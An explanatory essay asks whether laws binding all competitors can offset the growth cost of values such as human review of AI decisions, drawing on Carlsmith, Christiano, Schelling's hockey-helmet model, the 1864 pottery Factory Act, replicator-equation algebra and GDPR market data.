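# Uniform binding rules and the competitive cost of human-centered values

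## What are costly values, and why might a common rule make them affordable?

A costly value is anything a person, firm or state wants that slows the growth of its wealth or power. A shop owner who closes on Sundays has one, and so does a government that holds back a profitable technology until it understands the dangers. Researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence have taken up such values because they worry about competition. If AI comes to do most of the world's work, and some of its owners direct it only at growth, owners who also want other things may fall further behind each year, until they have little influence on what happens in the world.

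A common rule is one proposed remedy. When a law or treaty makes every competitor accept a burden that the more scrupulous ones would have accepted anyway, the scrupulous may not be at a disadvantage. Economists and legislators applied this idea long before AI, to issues such as hockey helmets and the working hours of children in potteries.

### Two owners with obedient AI

Suppose two owners start with equal resources and equally capable AI, and each AI does exactly what its owner wants. One is a human-centered owner, meaning a person, firm or state whose AI serves it faithfully and which gives up some growth for other values. It has people review the AI's important decisions before they take effect, gives its people leisure, and refuses some profitable methods because they harm others. Its rival is a growth maximizer, which accepts no loss of growth for any other value and reinvests everything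 it earns.

Human review may turn out to be the most expensive of these habits. In *Can goodness compete?*, a talk from July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that at the limit of what technology allows, human labor will be "wildly uncompetitive" with other kinds. An owner who insists on review adds human labor to a process that could run without it, and delays the process while people read.

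Carlsmith separates labor from the values that direct it. When a parent hires a security guard, the guard's labor serves the parent's values. Similarly, people might stay influential after their work has lost its market value if very capable AI works for their ends. It then matters a good deal whether pursuing some ends makes it harder to compete than pursuing others.

One answer is that goals don't affect how well someone can compete. In 2019, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), introduced the term *strategy-stealing assumption* for the claim that owners with good values can copy any rival's strategy and so gain as much influence per unit of resources. Carlsmith illustrates it with a utilitarian competing against a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The utilitarian can gather resources by the same means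 as the machine, and they differ only in what they eventually make with those resources.

The argument for the assumption relies on symmetry. Suppose a rival with bad aims controls 1 percent of the world's resources and people with decent aims control the other 99 percent. Those people could divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the rival and using the same methods. Each group should then expect to do as well as the rival, so together they should keep 99 percent. The influence they gain has to be flexible enough to use for any purpose later, because people do not yet know everything they will want.

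If the 99 groups devote only a tenth of their resources to long-run influence and spend the rest on other things, while the rival devotes everything to influence, the rival's share of the total effort rises from 1 percent to about 9 percent. This happens even if nobody outwits the groups and their AI does not fail.

Whether a value is costly in this way depends largely on whether it can wait until after growth. An owner who wants a large park can grow first and plant the park later, so the wish doesn't slow growth in the meantime. Review of decisions cannot wait, because a review held long after the decision protects no one. Leisure for people now alive cannot wait either, and an owner who objects to cruel methods cannot undo the cruelty by being kind later. Costly values mostly concern how growth happens and who has to live through it.

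Carlsmith lists further ways for the strategy-stealing assumption to fail. Agents that refuse to lie, cheat or steal may face rivals that are willing to. The most competitive methods may involve suffering or tyranny, which a decent owner counts as a loss but a growth maximizer does not. Good values may require protecting frail human bodies, which gives an enemy something to threaten. An agent that cares little whether its successors share its aims can put less effort into making sure that they do. Some values may be easier to persuade people of than others, and an agent that reflects less may act sooner. Carlsmith offers these as possibilities, does not measure any of them, and concludes that the assumption "may well be false in important ways".

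### The alignment tax and the values tax

Writers on AI use "tax" loosely to mean any competitive handicap. The *alignment tax* is the handicap a developer takes on by making an AI pursue the intended goal at all. In Carlsmith's example, it is harder to train a system to pursue goodness than to get more clicks, because a developer can count clicks but goodness is hard to measure.

The *values tax* is the growth an owner loses because of what it values, even when its AI is perfectly obedient. If an owner could grow at 10 percent a year, but review, leisure and restraint reduce that to 8 percent, its values tax is 2 percentage points. Carlsmith attributes this tax to the content of the values, and argues that it would remain even after engineers had removed every disadvantage that technical alignment research addresses.

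The alignment tax and the values tax call for different remedies. A better training method lowers the alignment tax for anyone who adopts it, and a growth maximizer has reason to adopt it because it also wants a system that follows instructions. Technical progress does less to lower the values tax. Faster tools for human reviewers would reduce it somewhat, but a better-aligned AI will also follow its owner's expensive instructions more exactly. If the owner wants people to have their evenings free, even perfect alignment won't reduce the cost of those free evenings.

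### The argument in premises

If research cannot remove the values tax, owners might turn to a *binding rule*, which is a law, treaty or norm backed by penalties for breaking it.

1. Competition turns on relative position. What an owner can secure in the long run depends on its share of the world's resources and influence.
2. An equal cost does not change relative position. If every competitor slows down by the same amount, each keeps its place.
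3. Rules can equalize costs. A binding rule can make the growth maximizer pay for the review, leisure and restraint that the human-centered owner pays for already.
4. Therefore rules can remove the disadvantage that comes from having costly values.

The claim about relative position is most plausible where competitors divide something fixed, such as land or votes, and less reliable where absolute strength matters. A rule that slows every member of a bloc preserves their ranking within the bloc but weakens them all relative to anyone outside it. Slower growth also does harm even when no competitor gains on another, because it delays things like useful medicines, and a human-centered owner has more reason than most to care about that delay.

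If an equal cost takes the same number of points off each competitor's growth rate, it follows almost by arithmetic that their relative positions don't change. A new cost imposed on both owners would therefore leave the gap between them the same. The rule helps only because the human-centered owner already bore the cost of review, so only the growth maximizer takes on a new one. Before the rule, review was a *relative cost*, one that lowers a single competitor's position against the others, but under the rule everyone bears it.

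Most of the doubt concerns the premise that rules can equalize costs. Rules govern conduct that somebody can check, and parts of the values tax have little to do with conduct. Carlsmith's list includes both kinds. A ban on fraud, if it works, deprives the growth maximizer of an advantage over owners who never cheated. A duty of human review might do the same, provided that the reviewers have the time and authority to refuse; otherwise the maximizer will hire people to approve everything. But no statute can give a vulnerable population to an owner that has none to protect, or make a subtle value as easy to argue for as a crude one. Regulation also has more familiar problems: the same duty can be cheap for one firm and ruinous for another, production can move abroad, inspectors may be few, and a state may decline to join.

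The word "can" also makes the conclusion weaker than it sounds. The premises support the claim that a suitable rule would remove the disadvantage, but they don't show that anyone could pass and enforce such a rule. The older cases are better evidence on that question than the logic is.

### Hockey helmets

The best-known example of the idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). It begins with a 1969 *Newsweek* report on why hockey players would not wear helmets, published shortly after Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury from a hockey stick. The Chicago star Bobby Hull blamed vanity. Many players believed that a helmet would make them less effective and put them at a disadvantage, and others feared that opponents would laugh at them. One player thought it foolish not to wear a helmet but didn't wear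 one "because the other guys don't". If the league made helmets compulsory, he added, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind". Another player, Don Awrey, said after seeing Green's injury that he would start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling notes that he did not.

A few remarks to a reporter are weak evidence of what a whole league wants. A column in the Taipei Times (2005), written when Schelling won the Nobel Prize, makes the stronger claim that players always skate without helmets when they are free to choose, but almost always favor a rule requiring helmets when they vote in secret. Secret ballots are better evidence because they free players from the fear of ridicule that the magazine had reported.

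Schelling's article turns the anecdote into a model, the prisoner's dilemma with many players. Each of *n* people chooses whether to show restraint. Not showing it is better for the person choosing, whatever the others do, but everyone is better off the more the others show restraint. There is also a number *k*, greater than one, such that if at least *k* people show restraint, they do better than if nobody had. Those who hold out do better still, and their choice leaves the restrained people worse off.

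If *k* is well below *n*, a voluntary group can benefit its own members despite free riders. In Schelling's example, shipowners share the cost of a lighthouse. Once enough of them pay, each payer gains, no matter how many others use the light for free. In whaling, by contrast, if enough ships hunt without limit, the whalers who hold back cannot make themselves better off by doing so, however many of them there are. If *k* equals *n*, an agreement is worth signing only if it includes everybody.

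Schelling also distinguishes two kinds of cases in which uncoordinated choices turn out badly. In the first, the better arrangement holds by itself once people expect it, as when everyone drives on the same side of the road. In the second, it collapses without coercion, an enforceable contract or some way to make each person's choice depend on everyone else's. The many-player dilemma is of the second kind, so a human-centered owner would want a rule with penalties and would get little from a declaration of principles.

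Schelling observes that compulsion can also change what an act means, an effect the numbered argument leaves out. A hockey player who chooses to wear a helmet may look timid, but nobody thinks that of a baseball batter whose league requires one. Schelling suspects that motorcyclists wear helmets more gladly in states that require them. Some of the cost of restraint is embarrassment, and a common rule can remove that part, whereas in the numbered argument the rule only makes everyone share the cost.

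Unlike the two owners, Schelling's hockey players all want the rule, because he deliberately assumes they have the same payoffs. Each prefers a league where everyone wears a helmet to one where nobody does. Carlsmith calls such contests negative-sum dynamics and is fairly hopeful about them, because every participant has a reason to want an agreement. A growth maximizer has no such reason, since it loses from the rule and would vote against it. Carlsmith thinks some competitors of this type would refuse any bargain. The hockey example therefore explains why people who share a value may fail to act on it. English industry provides a better precedent for a rule that binds people who do not share the value.

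Schelling cautions that the people who want to organize restraint among themselves may be racketeers enforcing silence or businessmen forming a monopoly. Competitors' requests for a common rule therefore don't prove that the rest of the public should want it.

### The Staffordshire potteries

In the early 1860s about 11,000 children and young people worked in the potteries, some 4,500 of them aged between eight and twelve. H. A. Bruce, the minister in charge of the bill, described their work in a Commons debate in June 1864, recorded in UK Parliament's *Bill 55 second reading*. They worked eleven or twelve hours a day under the best masters and sometimes thirteen or fourteen under the worst. Boys turned the potter's wheel, or carried newly molded ware into drying stoves where the temperature was often between 120 and 130 degrees Fahrenheit.

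Twenty-six firms, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned the government for legislation. In the petition, which Karl Marx quotes in *Capital Volume One*, they wrote that much as they deplored these evils, "it would not be possible to prevent ..." between manufacturers. According to Bruce's summary, this was because only a portion of the employers would consent. Marx dates the petition to the beginning of 1863, but it may be somewhat older. Bruce told the House that the firms had also urged the government to appoint a commission of inquiry, and Parliament appointed one in 1862, according to a local history page, *Scriven's Report on Child Labour in the pottery industry in 1840*.

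Marx read the petition as proof that competition prevented any single capitalist from shortening children's hours. The firms' own words support a slightly narrower reading, that they expected a voluntary agreement to fail because some rivals would stay out. The masters also could not control the workmen on whom the children depended, according to a September 1863 report in the magazine Once a Week. Many potters idled on Monday and Tuesday and then worked late for the rest of the week to catch up, and the boys who served them had to keep the same hours. Bruce told the Commons that these workmen themselves employed the boys, and commissioners had found that masters feared a tumult if they interfered. So the firms wanted a law to bind their competitors and, it seems, to strengthen their position against their own workforce.

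The 26 petitioning firms were a minority of the 180 manufactories that Once a Week counted in the district, though the magazine described them as among the principal ones. The smaller manufacturers told the magazine that they could not afford machinery to replace the boys who turned the wheels. A large firm could therefore support the law out of decency and also expect it to burden smaller rivals more. It is unclear from the sources how much each consideration mattered.

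The manufacturers also disagreed with the government about which rule to have. Viscount Ingestre, speaking for them, said that the memorial had asked for a ban on employing children under ten, and he opposed the half-time system, under which children divided the day between work and school. Alderman Copeland, a manufacturer himself, wanted the ban at ten and a limit of seven and a half hours a day from that age. Others preferred the law that already covered mines. Bruce answered with reports from school inspectors, who had found that the mines law did little for education, partly because any schoolmaster could certify that a boy could read. One member, Charles Adderley, accepted the half-time system and summed up the case for the bill by calling the Factory Act "a protection of the good manufacturer against the bad".

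According to The Peel Web, a history site, the resulting Factory Acts Extension Act of 1864 applied the existing factory law to six new industries. That law prohibited the employment of children under eight and limited those under thirteen to six and a half hours a day. The potteries got shorter hours than Copeland had proposed, but also a lower starting age. For thirty months, to allow time to adjust, the bill let employers treat children of twelve as "young persons", who could work longer. It also required cleaning and ventilation, and let masters make special rules on these matters and punish workmen who defied them. Bruce said the masters regarded this power as essential. The *Factory Acts Extension Act 1867* confirms that the 1864 Act included sections on sanitary measures and special rules.

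Three years later, the 1867 Act extended the rules to all other factories with fifty or more workers, and to some named trades regardless of size, according to UK Parliament's history of the subject. The rule that 26 firms had sought for one district had become close to a general rule for manufacturing.

The episode is good evidence of motive for the argument in premises, because firms with money at stake asked the state to bind them on the ground that their rivals would not bind themselves. It is weaker evidence that the Act removed the petitioners' disadvantage. Testing that would require comparing their costs and sales with those of the firms that had not signed, before and after 1864. Bruce did have one reason to expect a modest cost for everyone, since potteries in Glasgow and Newcastle were already using machines for some of the children's work.

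Marx describes a case that shows what the pottery firms may have feared from a private agreement. Cotton manufacturers in Blackburn agreed among themselves to work short time until November 1871. The wealthier mill owners used the drop in output to expand their business at the expense of the smaller owners. The smaller owners then urged their workers to agitate for a nine-hour day and promised money for the campaign.

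### Ways around a rule

Earlier factory laws had failed before the potters asked for one. Marx counts five labor laws between 1802 and 1833 for which Parliament voted no money, so there were no officials to carry them out. Economists of regulation would call this an *enforcement gap*, the difference between what a rule demands and what violators expect to pay for breaking it. When violators expect to pay nothing, only conscientious employers bear the cost of the rule, and they are no better off than without it, and possibly worse off. The Act of 1833 did provide inspectors, but some mill owners who obeyed it still petitioned Parliament about competitors who broke the law and undersold them.

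*Regulatory arbitrage* means arranging an activity so that lighter rules apply to it, which can be done without breaking any law. The Act of 1844 barred children who had worked in the morning from working after one o'clock, but it did not say how employers were to space the hours of children who started at noon or later. Some owners therefore started children in the afternoon and kept them until half past eight at night alongside the men. Marx cites figures given to the Commons showing that 3,742 children in 257 factories worked this pattern in July 1850, within the letter of the Act.

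*Jurisdiction shopping* means choosing a legal home for its lighter rules. A company can do this without moving its operations, by registering in another state or country whose law then governs some of its affairs. This would have done little for a Staffordshire pottery, because the Factory Acts applied to the building where the children worked, wherever the company was registered.

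## When does a shared cost leave every competitor's share unchanged?

Mill owners who evaded the Factory Acts left the employers who obeyed to bear a cost that Parliament meant for everyone. Measuring how much this unevenness matters requires following each competitor's share over time, because a competitor that gains a little this year starts next year with more. Some short algebra also shows that "the same cost for everyone" can mean several things, most of which change shares.

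### The share equation

Suppose that competitor *i* holds a share *s*ᵢ of all the resources in the contest, and that its resources grow at the rate *g*ᵢ. Write *ḡ* for the average growth rate, in which each competitor counts in proportion to its share. Then:

change in *s*ᵢ per year = *s*ᵢ × (*g*ᵢ − *ḡ*)

A competitor's share is its own resources divided by everyone's combined resources. Its resources grow at rate *g*ᵢ and the combined resources at rate *ḡ*, so its share grows at rate *g*ᵢ − *ḡ*.

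Now take the same amount *c* off every competitor's growth rate. Because the shares add up to one, the average falls by exactly *c* as well, and the two subtractions cancel:

(*g*ᵢ − *c*) − (*ḡ* − *c*) = *g*ᵢ − *ḡ*

If two owners each hold half the resources and grow at 10 and 8 percent a year, the faster owner grows 1 point above the average, and its share rises by about half a percentage point in the first year. If both lose 2 points of growth, the faster owner is still 1 point above the average, and its share still rises by about half a point. If only the faster owner loses 2 points, both grow at 8 percent and their shares stay the same. A binding rule is supposed to produce this last case by imposing on the growth maximizer a cost that the human-centered owner already bears.

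Biologists use the same equation to describe how types of behavior spread through a population. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) call it the replicator equation in their survey, *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*. Each type's frequency grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. The payoffs come from a table in which each column lists what every type earns against one type of opponent. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that adding a constant to every entry in a column does not affect the equation.

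*Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013) gives a short proof that shares are unaffected when every type loses the same amount against a given opponent. Suppose that opponent makes up a fifth of the population, and every type's payoff against it falls by 5. Each type meets it a fifth of the time, so each type's overall payoff falls by 1. The population average also falls by 1, so the difference between each type's payoff and the average stays the same. According to *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026), the game theorist Jörgen Weibull calls such payoff changes "local shifts" because they can differ from one opponent to the next.

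This result also holds when the shared cost varies over time or depends on who else is competing, provided that at each moment it takes the same percentage of everyone's resources. If the presence of growth maximizers forces all competitors to spend an extra 1 percent of their resources each year on defense, that spending makes everyone poorer but doesn't change anyone's share.

A similar cancellation appears in finance. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), which compares investors who learn in different ways, finds that the total size of the economy doesn't affect their relative wealth. The total can follow any path, as long as it stays within an upper limit and doesn't approach zero.

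Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) compares a market to a race in which "the award goes to the relatively fastest", even if every competitor is slow. But it also holds that firms which suffer losses disappear, so a shared cost leaves shares unchanged only while every competitor can survive it. For example, if a rule takes 9 percentage points of growth from two owners growing at 10 and 8 percent, the first then grows at 1 percent and the second shrinks at 1 percent. The gap is still 2 points, but the second owner may run out of lenders before it runs out of resources.

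The length of the accounting period also matters slightly. The cancellation is exact when growth is continuous. In the stepwise version of the equation, Hofbauer and Sigmund include a background payoff that everyone receives, and it does not cancel. With annual accounts, an owner growing at 10 percent doubles its size relative to one growing at 8 percent in 37.8 years. If both rates fall by 2 points, the doubling takes 37.1 years. This difference is negligible for two steady growers. With three or more strategies, Hofbauer and Sigmund report that the stepwise version can behave in more complicated ways than the continuous one, and that a larger background payoff reduces the difference between the two versions.

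A more practical difficulty is that an "equal" cost has to take the same number of percentage points off each competitor's growth rate. This means taking the same percentage of each competitor's resources every year, so an owner with a hundred times the resources has to pay a hundred times as much. Few regulations charge people this way.

### A cost in proportion to growth

Some costs are higher for competitors that grow faster. A tax on profits is one example, and a requirement that people check each new product before sale could be another, if faster-growing competitors release more products.

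Suppose the cost cuts everyone's growth by a quarter. The owner growing at 10 percent slows to 7.5 percent, and the owner growing at 8 percent slows to 6 percent. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.5, so the faster owner needs about 46 years to double its lead instead of 35. A proportional cost therefore helps the slower owner relative to the faster one, even though it slows both.

The tax gains the slower owner only time. *Evolution via imitation among like-minded individuals* (2013) states the general result for the replicator equation, which is that multiplying every payoff by the same positive number changes only the time scale. Under the tax, the shares pass through the same values in the same order, but more slowly. When the slower owner has doubled its resources, it holds the same share as it would have held after doubling them without the tax. The delay is still useful if the owner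 can use it, for example, to negotiate a better rule or make human review cheaper.

People who spend on other things lose influence to those who only save. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) suggests in passing that a majority might recover this influence "by taxing savers". A flat yearly tax on wealth would not achieve this, because it lowers every growth rate by the same number of percentage points, so shares would shift just as they would without the tax. The tax would have to fall on what people save or earn, or the government would have to give the proceeds to people whose wealth grows more slowly.

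### A fixed sum for each competitor

Other costs, such as a license fee, a yearly audit, or a compliance officer's salary, are the same amount of money for everyone. These costs affect competitors' growth more unequally than any other kind.

Suppose two firms both grow at 8 percent a year, one with resources of $1 billion and the other with $100 million, and a rule costs each of them $2 million a year. In the first year the large firm loses 0.2 points of growth and the small one loses 2 points. As the firms grow, the $2 million becomes a smaller fraction of each one's resources, and their growth rates converge. Over the long run the rule has the same effect as taking $25 million from each firm at the start, since $25 million growing at 8 percent yields $2 million a year. The ratio of the large firm's resources to the small firm's therefore rises from ten and levels off at thirteen. A firm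 that starts with less than $25 million cannot earn enough to cover the charge, so it shrinks until it closes.

The small Staffordshire potters who could not afford machines to replace the boys feared something like this. A small human-centered owner could therefore ask for a common rule and end up worse off under it.

A charge on each unit sold can also change shares, because competitors adjust how much they sell in response. Cowan (2023), in *Welfare-Increasing Monopolization*, models retailers who pay the same wholesale price but differ in their other costs, and who each decide how much to sell given what the others sell. If the demand curve is a straight line, a rise in the wholesale price leads every retailer to cut its sales by the same number of units. If one retailer sells 60 units and its rival 40, and each cuts 10, the larger one's share rises from 60 to 62.5 percent.

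With a differently shaped demand curve, the less efficient retailers, which are also the smaller ones, can gain share instead. Cowan's formula implies that unequal retailers keep their shares only if each extra dollar on the price cuts demand by the same percentage. In one of his examples, with five retailers and a sharply curved demand curve, the higher cost leads any retailer with more than 24 percent of the market to sell more. Whether a cost is neutral thus depends on how competitors respond to it, which a legislator can't determine from the text of a rule.

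The fixed sum also helps to distinguish one-time costs of holding values from recurring ones. Christiano argues that people who care about things besides the long run may give a single-minded rival only a one-time advantage if they put part of their wealth in a fund that reinvests everything it earns. They lose share at the start, but the fund then keeps pace. If they insist that people review the fund's decisions, or forbid it some profitable methods, the fund grows more slowly and loses share every year. Christiano accepts that a competitor with no scruples about how it gets resources could pull ahead, and that strong scruples probably break the strategy-stealing assumption unless the majority can agree to suppress the unscrupulous. A binding rule most needs to equalize these recurring costs.

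### What remains after a rule

The accounting that follows is this reference's own illustration, with hypothetical numbers. It measures everything in percentage points of growth a year.

The human-centered owner gives up *c* because of its values, with or without a rule. The rule demands conduct that costs this owner *r*, which is no more than *c*, because a law can write down only some of what the owner cares about. The growth maximizer then has three options:

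- **Comply**, at a cost of *kr*. The multiplier *k* compares the maximizer's cost of compliance with the human-centered owner's. If *k* is 0.6, the maximizer can do what the rule asks for 60 percent of the price. (This *k* has nothing to do with the one in Schelling's model.)
- **Move** out of the rule's reach, at a yearly cost of *m*.
- **Violate** the rule, at an expected penalty of *pF*, where *p* is the yearly chance of getting caught and *F* is the penalty.

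Since it cares only about growth, it takes whichever is cheapest. The *residual disadvantage*, the part of the values tax that remains after the rule has imposed costs on rivals, is therefore:

residual disadvantage = *c* − min(*kr*, *m*, *pF*)

Suppose *c* is 3, *r* is 2.5, *k* is 0.6, *m* is 2, *p* is 0.1 and *F* is 8. Complying costs the maximizer 1.5 points, moving costs 2, and violating costs 0.8. So the maximizer violates the rule, which leaves the human-centered owner with a disadvantage of 2.2 points.

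The ratio of the maximizer's resources to the human-centered owner's doubles in about 23 years without the rule and about 32 years with it. If the two start out equal, the human-centered owner holds 18 percent of their combined resources after fifty years without the rule, and 25 percent with it. Any lasting gap in their growth rates will eventually reduce the human-centered owner's share to almost nothing, so at this level of enforcement the rule only delays the loss.

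The same terms apply to the older cases. Parliament voted no money to enforce its early labor laws, so *p* was close to zero and the residual was nearly all of *c*. The mill owners who started children's shifts after noon complied with the letter of the Act at a very low *k*.

A rule can change which conduct is profitable even if the maximizer shares none of the values behind it. In an analogy from Alchian, thousands of travelers leave Chicago on roads they picked at random, and only one road has gasoline stations. If someone moves the gasoline to another road, different travelers keep going, although nobody has changed route.

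The formula assumes that the rule adds nothing to the human-centered owner's costs. If that owner now has to document reviews that it used to hold informally, the cost of the paperwork adds to the residual. The formula also treats growth rates as constant, but how profitable a way of doing business is can depend on how many others do the same. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes models in which prices shift as capital moves between firms, so the market may never settle and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. Carlsmith doubts that there is a single scale of competitiveness, since A may beat B, and B beat C, while C beats A. These complications make the doubling times rough, but an equal cost still cancels at each moment, whatever the growth rates are.

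The formula also treats *c* as fixed, but competition can change it. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, argues that when unethical conduct cuts costs, competition lowers prices and entrepreneurs' incomes, so they are willing to pay less for ethical conduct. An owner under this pressure might cut its restraint from 3 points to 1. This would shrink its disadvantage only by giving up most of what the rule was meant to protect, so a small gap between competitors is weak evidence that a rule is working. Shleifer adds that competition may be good for ethics in the long run, because growth raises incomes and richer people will pay more to behave well. If so, a rule that slows everyone equally could leave shares unchanged and still reduce what people are willing to spend on their values.

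### Values that no rule codifies

The residual disadvantage has two parts. In the example, 0.5 of the 2.2 points is the difference between *c* and *r*, the cost of values that the rule does not cover. The other 1.7 points is what the maximizer saves on the conduct the rule covers. Since it saves this by violating the rule, this part equals the enforcement gap.

Better enforcement can shrink only the second part. Even if the maximizer complied fully, at the same cost as the human-centered owner, the 0.5 points would remain, and the maximizer's lead would double in about 139 years. The disadvantage would disappear only if the maximizer bore a cost of at least 3 points. Under a rule that demands 2.5, *k* would have to be at least 1.2, and moving and violating would each have to cost at least 3 points. Compliance would then cost the maximizer more than it costs the owner who wanted the rule,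 which could happen if that owner has had years of practice at complying.

Research on investors shows how competition shifts to the choices a rule doesn't fix. Blume and Easley explain that markets select the investors whose share of wealth is growing fastest, and that this growth depends on both how much they save and where they invest it. *A Numerical Study on the Evolution of Portfolio Rules* likewise finds that a trader's share rises if he invests more than the market average and earns an above-average payoff. Blume and Easley note that in models where everyone reinvests the same fraction of their winnings, selection operates only on the choice of investments.

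A rule on leisure might equalize reinvestment in much the same way. If every owner has to give its people the same evenings off, the maximizer can no longer gain by skipping them. But it can still invest in profitable methods that the human-centered owner considers cruel, and this difference now determines which owner wins. A further rule could ban the cruel methods, if somebody can define and detect them. Carlsmith points out that selection happens at many levels at once, and asks whether anyone could stop all of it, or what that would even mean.

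Blume and Easley also give an example of a cost that would be hard to write into any rule. In some incomplete markets, where people can't trade claims on every possible event, over-optimistic investors bid up asset prices. Rational investors respond by consuming more now and saving less, and as a result they vanish from the market. Their choice is the best one by their own standards, so a regulator would have no mistake to correct.

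### The cheapest escape

The maximizer takes the option that loses it the least growth, so increasing the loss from the other options has no effect. The table shows the example with one or more numbers changed. All figures except the years are in points of growth a year.

| Case | Comply | Move | Violate | Residual disadvantage | Years for the lead to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | – | – | – | 3.0 | 23 |
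| The rule as described | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 32 |
| Moving costs twice as much | 1.5 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 32 |
| Chance of getting caught doubles to 0.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 46 |
| Chance of 0.4, and *k* rises to 1 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 69 |
| The same, and moving costs twice as much | 2.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 139 |

Doubling the cost of moving has no effect at first, because the maximizer would not have moved anyway. But it halves the residual in the last row, where moving had become the cheapest option. Better detection helps only until compliance becomes cheaper than violation. A government that wants to help human-centered owners would therefore need to know which method its growth maximizers use to avoid the rule, and to expect them to switch to another once it blocks that one.

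The form of the penalty matters too. A one-in-ten chance of losing 8 percent of one's resources and a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 80 percent both cost an average of 0.8 points a year, so a firm that maximizes expected profit would treat them alike. Blume and Easley describe the Kelly rule, a way of betting that maximizes the expected growth rate of wealth, and an owner who maximizes growth would reason the same way. For this owner, the second penalty takes about 1.6 points a year off long-run growth, because recovering from an 80 percent loss requires growing fivefold. Complying costs 1.5 points, so the owner would do better to comply. Rare and ruinous penalties may therefore deter growth maximizers better than frequent small ones, if a court is willing to impose them.

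When there are several growth maximizers, each has its own costs of complying, moving and violating, and the firm with the lowest-cost option grows fastest. Blume and Easley report that if a single trader's rule gives it the highest expected growth rate of wealth share, that trader eventually controls all the wealth in the economy. A rule that binds nine maximizers tightly and a tenth loosely would slow the nine, but the human-centered owner's long-run share would depend on the tenth.

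## Does one rule cost every competitor the same?

The same law can cost each competitor a different amount. Some compliance work, such as reading the law and reporting to the regulator, is nearly the same for every firm, so it costs small firms more relative to their size. Costs also depend on technology, as they did for the small potters who could not afford machines. Legislators also create differences on purpose by exempting small firms or letting existing plants keep to an older standard.

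Since these causes can work against each other, it takes measurement to find out who pays most.

### Compliance work and the size of the firm

In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) estimated how much firms pay their own staff to comply with government rules. They rated 19,636 job tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, and used the ratings to estimate how much of each occupation's work is compliance. They applied these estimates to official data on jobs and pay at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. The average firm spent 1.34 percent of its wage bill on compliance under their narrowest definition, and 3.33 percent under a broad definition that includes tax work.

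Firms with around 500 employees spent the largest share of wages on compliance, 47 percent more than the smallest firms' share and 18 percent more than the largest firms'. Fixed costs seem to explain the decline above 500 employees, because a big firm can afford specialists to handle compliance. Specialists' share of compliance spending almost triples between firms of 50 employees and firms of 5,000. The pattern below 500 employees fits a legal system that exempts small firms from many requirements. Trebbi and colleagues found no evidence that regulators' enforcement effort differed enough by firm size to matter.

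So regulation does not generally burden the smallest firms most, at least in the United States. But the figures average over every rule a firm faces, and a single rule without exemptions could still burden the smallest firms most. The figures also omit the costs of outside lawyers and abandoned projects, and they cannot include companies that never opened because the rules deterred their founders.

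The differences are fairly small, too. If a typical firm spends about 1.3 percent of its wages on compliance, 47 percent more is roughly another half a percent of wages. A human-centered owner should worry more that size has no fixed connection with values. If the scrupulous firm has 500 employees and its ruthless competitor has 5,000, the scrupulous firm pays a larger share of its wages, and the opposite is true if their sizes are reversed.

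### Web vendors after the GDPR

A uniform rule can affect suppliers unequally because of how their customers respond, even when every supplier spends the same on compliance. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforceable since May 25, 2018, limits how firms handle the personal data of people in the EU. Most websites rely on outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors or host content, and these vendors often receive visitors' data. A website can reduce its legal risk by dropping some of these vendors.

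In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) scanned more than 27,000 popular websites throughout 2018, through a connection that appeared to come from France. A week after enforcement began, the average number of vendors per site had fallen roughly 15 percent, from 14.5 to about 12.5. About three quarters of the fall came within two days of the deadline.

Over the same period, concentration among vendors rose by 17 percent. Johnson and colleagues measured it with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all market shares and reaches 10,000 under a monopoly. The index rose from 146 to 171. It would have stayed the same if every vendor had lost the same percentage of its websites, which is equivalent to the share equation's result about equal costs. Websites mostly kept the big vendors. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform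 and a competitor, and then dropped one of them, kept Google 98.9 percent of the time. Among vendors other than Google and Facebook, concentration fell by about 6 percent.

The websites' own choices seem to be the main cause of the rise in concentration, more than visitors consenting more readily to familiar companies. Concentration rose by 16.5 percent among sites with no tool for requesting consent, not far below the 19.8 percent among sites that had one. Sites may choose a large vendor because it offers a better product or looks like a safer partner when a regulator asks questions.

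The penalty also made the same rule affect websites differently. Fines can reach 4 percent of a firm's worldwide revenue, so a site with few European visitors risks a large sum for a small part of its business. Such sites cut more vendors than sites with mostly European visitors, and Johnson and colleagues suspect the design of the fine is why.

By the end of 2018, the number of vendors and their overall concentration had returned to about their old levels, but advertising, the category regulators watched most closely, was still about 6 percent more concentrated. Websites had been adding vendors for years before the GDPR, so it is hard to tell a fading effect from ordinary growth. Regulators also fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020. The immediate effect is clearer, and it is some evidence against the argument in premises. The privacy rule moved market share toward two companies,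 and nothing in the data indicates that they valued privacy more than the vendors that lost share.

### Factories that were already safe

American manufacturing in the 1970s is a more encouraging example. Where unions had bargained for safer plants before the federal government regulated workplace safety, employers had already paid for much of what the new rules required, while their non-union competitors had to catch up.

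In *Predation through Regulation* (1985, published in the Journal of Law and Economics in 1987), Bartel and Thomas call it a compliance asymmetry when evenly enforced rules cost one firm more than another. An enforcement asymmetry occurs when inspectors pursue some firms harder than others. Bartel and Thomas compared manufacturing industries from 1974 to 1978 to see how safety and pollution rules affected wages and profits. Few data existed on the cost of safety rules, so they used the penalties that inspectors imposed as a substitute. For pollution rules, they used firms' reported operating costs.

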